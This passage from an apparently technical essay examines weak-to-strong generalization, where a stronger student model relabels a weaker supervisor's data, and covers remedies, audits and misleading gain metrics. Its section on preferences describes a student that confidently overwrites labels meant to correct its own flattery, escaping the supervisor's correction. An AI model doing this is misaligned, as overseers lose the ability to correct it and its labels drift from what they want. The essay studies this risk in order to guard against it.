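Surprisingly, relabeling had made the labels more accurate. On the disputed examples, the student was right more often than the supervisor. Das and colleagues had found the opposite, that slightly less accurate labels produced a better student, but the errors in their given labels were random. A plausible explanation for the loss here is that a student easily learns wrong labels that match its own beliefs.

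Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of diversity. They think the student's own labels give it little new information, so training on them mostly increases its confidence. This fits the mechanism described above, but their evidence is indirect. They cite questions that the supervisor labeled correctly but the student still got wrong, which shows that the student failed to learn from some good labels, but not how confident it was. Measuring its confidence in wrong answers, as was done for the image classifiers, would be a better test.

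The experiment also omitted most of the precautions a careful scheme would use. The student predicted labels for examples it had trained on, and its answer always replaced the weak label, even when the student was uncertain. Like the failure of iterative label refinement without the supervisor's feedback, the result is evidence against replacing labels wholesale. It doesn't rule out changing a small number of labels based on confident predictions on held-out examples.

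Their remedy uses the student's labels to decide which weak labels to keep:

1. Train the student on the weak labels and have it relabel the data.
2. Separate the examples on which student and supervisor agree from those on which they disagree.
3. Train a classifier, which they call a reward model, to accept the agreed answers and reject the student's answers in the disagreements.
4. Apply this classifier to all the weak labels and keep the ones it accepts.
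5. Train the strong model on all the weak labels first, and then on the selected ones.

The goal is a set of labels that are accurate but differ from those the student would produce on its own. The selected labels were more accurate than either the full set of weak labels or the student's labels. With the smallest supervisor, PGR rose from about 30% to 50%. The 7-billion-parameter student gained little, probably because its supervisor's labels were already mostly right. Skipping the first stage of training and using only the selected labels gave worse results. In a further test with students of up to 72 billion parameters, the method still beat plain training on the weak labels.

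Step 3 is odd because the student was right more often than the supervisor when they disagreed, so the classifier learns to reject many correct answers. This does less harm than it could because the student's answers never enter the final training data. But that also means the method can drop a wrong weak label but can't replace it with the student's correct answer.

In another experiment, they replaced the labels for some tasks with worse ones from a smaller supervisor, and the student's performance on the other tasks barely changed. If damage stays within a task like this, good results on the rest of the data don't reveal it.

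### When the student's confidence helped

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) found that retraining a student on the examples where it is most confident worked well, though this might be expected to cause confirmation bias. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. For example, most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. It will then do badly on the minority group, cows in deserts and camels in pastures.

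Liu and colleagues studied how weak-to-strong learning is affected when this minority's share differs between datasets. The minority makes up a share η_ℓ of the data with true labels used to train the supervisor, η_u of the weakly labeled data used to train the student, and η_t of the test data. Their theory covers linear regression on fixed features. The supervisor's features mix the object with the background more heavily than the student's do.

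The formulas are simplest if the two models represent the background in completely different ways and the student has plenty of data. Up to a common factor, the expected errors are then

supervisor: p + (η_t − η_ℓ)² · M

student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² · M

where p is one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses, and M measures how far apart the two groups are. Suppose p = 2, M = 20, η_ℓ = 0.4 and η_t = 0.5. The supervisor's error is 2.2. If the student's data has the same minority share as the supervisor's, 0.4, the student's error is only 1. If that share is 0.1, the student's error is 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's, and more data of the same kind won't help.

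The reason is that the student in this case can't represent the background features that affect the supervisor's predictions, so it learns the supervisor's average behavior over the backgrounds in the student's own data. The supervisor is most reliable for the average background in the data it trained on, so the student picks up more of the supervisor's error when the student's data has a different mix of backgrounds.

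This leads to the counterintuitive prediction that giving the student balanced data can reduce the gain from weak-to-strong learning if the supervisor learned from data with few minority examples. Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with ten pairs of pretrained vision models, training only the final classification layer. Balancing the student's originally imbalanced data reduced the gain in average accuracy for seven to nine of the ten pairs, depending on the dataset.

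Their remedy has three steps. They first train the student on the weak labels. They then select the share of examples on which its predictions are most confident, such as the top 40%. Finally, they retrain it on those examples with the *weak* labels and a more forgiving loss,

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is now the student's probability for the weak label. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −log p. With q = 0.7 and p = 0.01, the loss is 1.37 instead of 4.61, and the pull toward the weak label is only about 4% as strong. The student can therefore keep disagreeing with a label it finds very unlikely.

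Tests of the method covered two situations, one with a biased supervisor and balanced student data, and the other with the imbalance reversed. The method improved average accuracy over plain weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvements were 7.0% on Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds), 4.3% on BFFHQ (age and gender), 7.5% on BG-COCO (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) and 11.7% on ImageNet-9 (objects and backgrounds). Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 21.1%, 3.8% and 7.7% on the first three datasets. There is no such figure for ImageNet-9 because it has no clearly defined groups. On Waterbirds, the method also beat the auxiliary confidence loss in both situations.

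Selecting confident examples accounted for much of the improvement. With a biased supervisor, retraining on all the examples rather than only the confident ones reduced average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while switching back to the ordinary loss reduced it by at most one point. With the imbalance reversed, selection and the new loss mattered about equally on most datasets.

In the biased-supervisor experiments that Liu and colleagues examined, the most confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and both models nearly always labeled them correctly. Selecting these examples removed many of the supervisor's errors. It also brought the student's data closer to the mix the supervisor had trained on, which the theory predicts will help.

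This is filtering, not relabeling, because the student's confidence determines only which weak labels it trains on. Relabeling the selected examples would have changed almost nothing, since the student's predictions already matched the weak labels. The results therefore support using confidence to find reliable weak labels, but they don't show that a confident student's predictions should replace the weak labels.

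The crucial difference from the hidden slice is that the student in these experiments was confident on typical images and unsure about unusual ones, whereas in the slice it was confident and wrong. Which case is more common depends on the student and the task, so success on images of birds and camels is only modest reassurance about language models. The method's settings also came from a search over several values, and the experimental splits included a validation set with true labels. A project with only weak labels would have to choose these settings some other way.

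### Facts, rules and preferences

A student that knows more chemistry than its supervisor can be good at correcting chemistry labels. But many labels record a preference, a rule or a value, such as which of two replies someone likes better or whether a reply breaks a company's policy. The right label then depends on what the supervisor wants, and knowing more facts doesn't give the student special authority on that.

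Suppose an online pharmacy wants every reply about doses to tell the customer to consult a pharmacist. Reply A does so, and reply B gives the same information more directly. The supervisor correctly labels A as better. The student's idea of a good reply comes from text written for other purposes, and it gives B a probability of 0.95. With the supervisor error rates from the earlier Bayesian example, the posterior for A is

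(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.12

so the label changes. The arithmetic is correct, but 0.95 is the wrong input. It estimates which reply people in general would prefer, while the calculation needs the probability that this pharmacy would prefer B. After enough such changes, a model trained on the dataset would no longer learn the pharmacy's rule.

Letting the student overwrite such labels also removes a check on the student. Suppose it favors flattering replies too much. Labels that mark a flattering reply as worse could correct this, but they are also the labels the student most confidently disagrees with. If 500 of 10,000 preference pairs have such labels, a rule that relabels up to 5% of pairs per round, starting with the most confident disagreements, could overwrite all 500 in a single round.

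Weak labels can also misstate what people want, because annotators work quickly, forget rules and overlook mistakes. The worker who misunderstood "random forest" presumably didn't want a chatbot to repeat the mistake. Someone may also prefer a reply only because they didn't notice that it gave the wrong dose. Changing that label would bring the data closer to what they want, so leaving every label alone isn't a neutral choice.

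The reply is correct, but it supports asking the supervisor again more than it supports letting the student decide. If the disagreement is about a fact, the student can point out the error and the supervisor can check it. If it is about a preference, the supervisor's considered answer is final. Splitting the judgment in two may also help. The pharmacy could ask separately whether the dose is correct and whether the reply follows its policy, and let the student overrule only the first answer. This requires two labels per reply, and some judgments are hard to divide this way.

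There is little experimental evidence on this risk, because most tests of relabeling use questions with known answers, and the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was inconclusive.

### What the remedies cost

A supervisor veto is the most direct protection against drift, because no label changes without the supervisor's agreement. Its main drawbacks are that it blocks some good corrections and takes time. Comparing a pair took 30 seconds to a minute in Ye and colleagues' human study, so 1,000 pairs would take between 8 and 17 hours per round. If time is limited, the veto is best used first on labels that depend on rules or preferences, where the supervisor's judgment matters most.

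Capping the number of labels that can change per round slows the feedback between mistakes and confidence. In the example with 100 questions, a cap of ten would leave 20 labels wrong after two rounds instead of 30, but all 100 would still be wrong by the tenth round, instead of the fourth. A cap is therefore most useful together with a limit on the number of rounds.

Capping changes separately in each part of the dataset can work better than a single cap on the whole. In the hidden-slice example, a single 5% cap allows 500 changes. If the student is most confident in the bad slice, all 500 will be mistakes there, and overall accuracy will fall to 75%. Separate 5% caps allow only 50 changes in the slice. If the 450 changes elsewhere are as precise as the average change there, overall accuracy rises to about 83%, which is higher than with no cap. But this leaves more than half of the available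 corrections for another round. Separate caps also require dividing the data by topic or source in advance, and a bad slice may not match any of those divisions.

Keeping a fixed share of the original labels can stop the student from becoming ever more confident. Suppose a random 20% of the labels in the hidden-slice example can never change. In the bad slice, 160 of the 1,000 labels will still be right after relabeling. A student that fits these labels but can't tell which examples are labeled correctly will give the wrong answer a probability of about 0.84. The student is still wrong, but its confidence no longer passes a threshold of 0.9. Keeping these labels lowers overall label accuracy only slightly here, from 81% to 80.8%.

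The reserved labels still contain the supervisor's errors. Repeating those labels more often during training, as Arazo and colleagues did with labeled images, would increase their influence but also reinforce the errors. If a project has some true labels, it is better to repeat those.

Several students can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two students would confidently overturn 10% of the correct labels, and a label changes only if both agree. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the correct labels change. If half of one student's mistakes are shared by the other, 5% change, and if their mistakes are identical, the second student provides no protection. Copies of the same base model trained on different halves of the data share their pretraining, so they will often make the same mistakes. Models from different developers are a better choice, although their errors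 also overlap. Each additional student must also be trained, and requiring agreement blocks some good corrections.

Restarting from the base model in every round requires a full training run each time and doesn't remove mistakes already in the dataset. In the 100-question example, all the labels end up wrong even if every round starts with a fresh copy of the base model. Restoring the original labels as well would undo the damage, and a student trained on them would again be confident enough to change only ten. But it would also discard every good correction from the later rounds.

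## Checking a corrected dataset and a claimed gain

None of these remedies guarantees that the corrected dataset is better than the original. A project that relies on a weak supervisor doesn't have true labels for every example, so it can't check the whole dataset directly. It can still count the changes, have someone check a sample of them, and compare the final student with students trained in simpler ways.

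### Checks that need no true labels

The easiest check is to log every change with its round, the old and new labels, and the example's topic. Suppose a dataset has 550 labels of A and 450 of B, and a round changes 240 labels from A to B but only 10 from B to A. The share of A falls from 55% to 32%. Someone who knows that the two classes are equally common can tell that the round changed too many labels from A to B. Without that knowledge, the count only shows that the student assigns A less often than the supervisor does.

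Counting changed labels by topic can reveal problems that don't show up in the total. In the hidden-slice example, 80% of the labels in the bad slice changed, compared with 12% elsewhere. A high rate is a reason to read some of the examples before reversing the changes, because the supervisor may simply have been poor at that topic.

The log also shows which labels change back and forth. Suppose the first round changes 150 labels and the second changes 60, of which 45 return to their original value. The log then lists 210 changes, but only 120 labels differ from the original dataset. The student is inconsistent on those 45 labels, so a person should check them or the supervisor's labels should stay, although labels that remain stable can also be wrong.

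Disagreement between held-out predictions and the *current* labels tends to fall over the rounds, whether or not the changes are correct. In the 1,000-example table, changing all 150 disputed labels removes every disagreement with that student's predictions, and would do so even if every change were a mistake. Disagreement with the *original* labels is more useful because the student's accuracy gain over them can't exceed it. If the student disagrees with the original labels on 4% of the held-out examples, it can't be 7 points more accurate than them on those examples. But if it disagrees on 15%, it could be anywhere from 15 points more accurate to 15 points less accurate.

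Agreement between two independently trained students has a similar limitation. When they give different answers, at least one is wrong, so students that disagree on 10% of examples have an average error of at least 5%. Their disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on error, because both can give the same wrong answer. For this check to be very useful, the students should come from different base models, and each should correct its own copy of the original weak labels. Comparing the two corrected datasets then shows which changes depend on the choice of student.

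A model's rising confidence in its labels is a poor sign that the labels are improving. In *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2024), language models labeled data over several rounds with no supervisor, and the most confident answers from each round served as examples for the next. Confidence in the selected answers rose steadily and then leveled off, while the accuracy of those answers fluctuated or fell after some rounds.

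All of these checks can also give good results when the student has learned the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements that had both a truth label and an unrelated label for political leaning. They asked language models which statements were true, using several methods that need no labels for the task. With almost every method, the answers matched political leaning better than truth. A relabeling student with this fault could be stable and confident and agree with other students, and the error would probably go unnoticed until someone read the changed examples. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, so it is unclear how much weak labels would have helped.

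### Auditing a sample of the changes

An audit estimates the precision of the changes directly. The auditor sees a random sample of the changed examples, each with its old and new labels in random order, and decides which label is right.

Suppose the auditor prefers the new label in 130 of 200 cases. The estimated precision is 65%, with a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 3.4 points, and a 95% margin of plus or minus 6.6 points. If relabeling changed 1,000 labels in a two-class dataset of 10,000, about 650 changes corrected a wrong label and 350 replaced a correct one. Label accuracy therefore rose by about 3 points, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 4.3 points.

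This assumes that the auditor is always right. If the auditor is right only 70% of the time, on good and bad changes alike, a true precision of 65% shows up as

0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.56

For an auditor with accuracy r, the correction is

true precision = (approved share − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

which here gives (0.56 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.65. Random mistakes pull the result toward 50%, so they make good changes look worse than they are. If the original count of 130 out of 200 had come from this auditor, the corrected estimate would be 87.5%.

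The correction also increases the uncertainty. With 56% approval in a sample of 200, the corrected estimate is 65% plus or minus 17 points, which no longer rules out 50%. Getting back to a margin of 6.6 points would take about 1,350 audited changes. Giving the auditor more time or better reference material may take less work, because an auditor who is right 90% of the time would reduce the margin to 8.4 points with the same 200 changes.

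The formula fails when the auditor shares the weak supervisor's errors. In a two-class task, a change is good exactly when the weak label was wrong, so an auditor with the same misconceptions is especially likely to reject good changes. Suppose the auditor is right 70% of the time on ordinary questions, but approves only 55% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. If the true precision is 65%, the auditor approves 43% of the sample and the formula gives an estimated precision of 32%, which would lead the project to discard changes that were mostly right.

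If u is the auditor's approval rate for good changes and v the rate for bad ones, the general correction is

true precision = (approved share − v) / (u − v)

It gives the right answer here, but estimating u and v requires disputed examples with known answers. Such examples are hardest to get where the auditor and the supervisor share a misconception. A larger sample doesn't help, so the audit needs someone with knowledge or tools that the supervisor lacked.

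Using a language model as the auditor carries the opposite risk, because it may share the student's errors. Suppose it approves 85% of good changes and 50% of bad ones. If 40% of the changes are good, it approves 64% of them overall. The simple formula, with an assumed auditor accuracy of 70%, would then estimate precision at 85% instead of the true 40%.

Auditors should also be able to answer "both wrong" or "no right answer". Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions and found that every label-free method was about as confident about the opinions as about the math. A confidence threshold would therefore let through label changes on items that have no right answer, and an auditor with only two options would have to approve or reject them anyway.

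The sample should include some unchanged labels too. In the 1,000-example table, the student and supervisor agree on 850 labels, of which 150 are wrong. Checking 100 of those 850 would reveal about 18 errors that checking only the changed labels would miss.

### Simpler ways to get the same gain

A good audit result doesn't show that the dataset will train a better student. To show that, relabeling has to beat naive finetuning that uses the same student, weak labels and tuning effort. Since relabeling trains several models, naive finetuning should also get several runs.

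The second comparison is with the student before finetuning. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that some students trained on chess puzzles by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models with no finetuning. The models had already learned something about good moves from pretraining data that included games by fairly strong players, and training on the weak labels apparently made them worse at using what they had learned.

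PGR cannot reveal this kind of loss. Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles, the untrained student 55%, the trained student 50% and the ceiling model 70%. PGR is then 0.5, even though training made the student worse.

Prompting the student with a few weakly labeled examples is another baseline that takes little compute. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that five such examples worked about as well as or better than naive finetuning for the largest students. Finetuning with the auxiliary confidence loss still generally did better.

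### Methods that ignore the weak labels

The most demanding baseline uses the student's knowledge without any weak labels. If it matches relabeling, the weak labels added little.

Zero-to-strong generalization, the method of Liu, Chao and colleagues, is close to relabeling without a supervisor:

1. Put a few examples with random labels in the model's prompt. For math, use worked solutions with their steps out of order.
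2. Have the model label the training questions and record its confidence.
3. Select the most confident answers, with equal numbers from each class.
4. Use them as the examples in the next prompt, and repeat for about four rounds.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B and then Mistral 7B. The classification scores are macro-F1 averages over 17 tasks, with eight examples in the prompt. Macro-F1 gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The math scores are average accuracies on two sets of word problems.

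| Examples in the prompt | Classification | Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 / 36.1 | 53.5 / 40.3 |
| Random labels or scrambled solutions | 50.3 / 51.0 | 38.9 / 35.4 |
| True labels | 56.6 / 57.5 | 62.2 / 53.4 |
| Zero-to-strong | 63.2 / 62.4 | 64.2 / 49.0 |

Beating true labels is less impressive when the prompts contain only eight of them, as they did here. With 16 examples, the two methods were within half a point of each other on classification. But the gains over a prompt with no examples are large, and they also appeared on a bigger model. Llama 3 70B solved 73.7% of GSM8K problems with no examples, 80.7% after four rounds and 82.3% with true solutions in its prompt.

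The method still needed some information about the task. When the first worked solutions were unrelated to the questions, accuracy on GSM8K stayed below 4% in every round. With seven other kinds of faulty solution, accuracy reached 50% to 54%.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a more elaborate method called *internal coherence maximization*, or ICM. It searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

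U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others, and α is the weight on this term. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both marked correct. The search starts from eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time, resolving contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

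| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging GSM8K solutions | True | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | True | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which blog author is male | True | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Alpaca (better chat response) | Human, one per example | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The Alpaca row matters most for relabeling because its human labels are real weak labels. Ignoring them worked better than training on them, so a relabeling scheme would have to beat 68.0% here to show that the human labels were useful.

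Wen, Ankner and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with true labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The ICM labels always worked better. Students trained on equally accurate labels can therefore differ in quality, which is another reason to test the student as well as audit the labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a 2026 theory paper, offers an explanation for such results. It treats the search for coherent answers as a form of regularization that favors answers with the shortest descriptions under the pretrained model.

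A simpler explanation is that these benchmarks need very little supervision. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) measured how far other methods closed the performance gap between an unaided prompt and a prompt full of true labels. A few examples with *random* labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Feeding the model's own predictions back into the prompt, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100%. A relabeling method can therefore get a high PGR on these datasets without learning much from its supervisor.

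They also found problems with the ICM results. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On TruthfulQA, the contradiction rule used groupings taken from the true labels, which leaks information. On the blog task, their unaided prompt scored about 75% instead of the 65% originally reported, and true labels scored about 78% instead of 80%, which shrank the gap between them from 15 points to 3. They suspect prompt formatting partly explains the difference, so an untrained baseline needs a carefully tested prompt.

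Label-free methods fail when the model can't guess what the supervisor wants. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance on it. Weak labels would help here, since even a supervisor who was right only 70% of the time would reveal the preference over enough examples. The Claude 4 Sonnet assistant they trained without human preference labels shows a milder version of the same limit: on average it matched a version trained with production-quality human labels, but it scored lower on math and code.

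Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, naive finetuning 76%, a label-free method 81%, relabeling 82% and the ceiling 90%. Relabeling has a PGR of 0.6, twice that of naive finetuning. But it beats the label-free method by only one point, which could easily be noise on a test of 1,000 questions. These scores would show that the student knew the task well, but they would provide almost no evidence about whether relabeling had made good use of the supervisor.

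### How a reported PGR can mislead

PGR is unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. Suppose the supervisor answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, the student 815 and the ceiling model 820. PGR is then 15/20, or 75%. If the student got ten more right, it would be 125%, and with ten fewer it would be 25%. The standard error of the student's score is about 12 questions, so chance alone could easily cause changes this large, and the 75% is very unreliable.

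The ceiling also depends on how many true labels the ceiling model gets. Shrivastava and colleagues found that increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy with true labels by about 10 points. Their label-free methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some collapsed. For example, if the supervisor scores 60% and the student 75%, raising the ceiling from 78% to 88% lowers the PGR from 0.83 to 0.54.

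True labels can influence a result even when the method never trains on them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their students against true labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and some datasets. Reporting the 75% peak from the failed ICM run would also mean using true labels, in this case to decide when to stop. Some label-free methods need true labels to tell which of their two output classes means "true". This is a single binary choice, but getting it wrong turns 70% accuracy into 30%.

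Selecting the best random seed has a similar effect, as in the automated search for methods described earlier. If ten runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best run is on average about 1.5 points above the mean. With a 10-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, reporting only that run adds about 0.15 to PGR.

Tests drawn from the same source as the training data can miss shortcuts that the student has learned. Canavan and colleagues modified GSM8K so that a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This change lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for most of the methods they tested. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. An evaluation of a relabeled student should include the same kind of test, along with harder questions and data from a new source.

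Class balance also matters, because many benchmarks have equal numbers of each class and real data often doesn't. Canavan and colleagues trained detectors for malicious computer commands on data that was at least 99% safe. They measured how often a detector ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing gives 50%. No method that learned from this data exceeded 75%.

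Finally, most experiments use a small language model as the supervisor, and its errors may be unlike a person's. The students may also have an unrealistic advantage. Burns and colleagues point out that simple science questions like those in their tests very probably appeared in the pretraining data, whereas a future model's superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text it has read. They also used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise vision models pretrained without class labels. These students still clearly outperformed AlexNet, so exposure during pretraining can't explain every gain.

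Human labels test a relabeling method better than a small model's labels do. On the blog task, five annotators labeled only 53.8% of the training examples correctly, and prompting with their labels failed to elicit most of the model's ability. A relabeling method that started from those labels and beat ICM's 79.7% would be more convincing than one with a high PGR under a small model's supervision.
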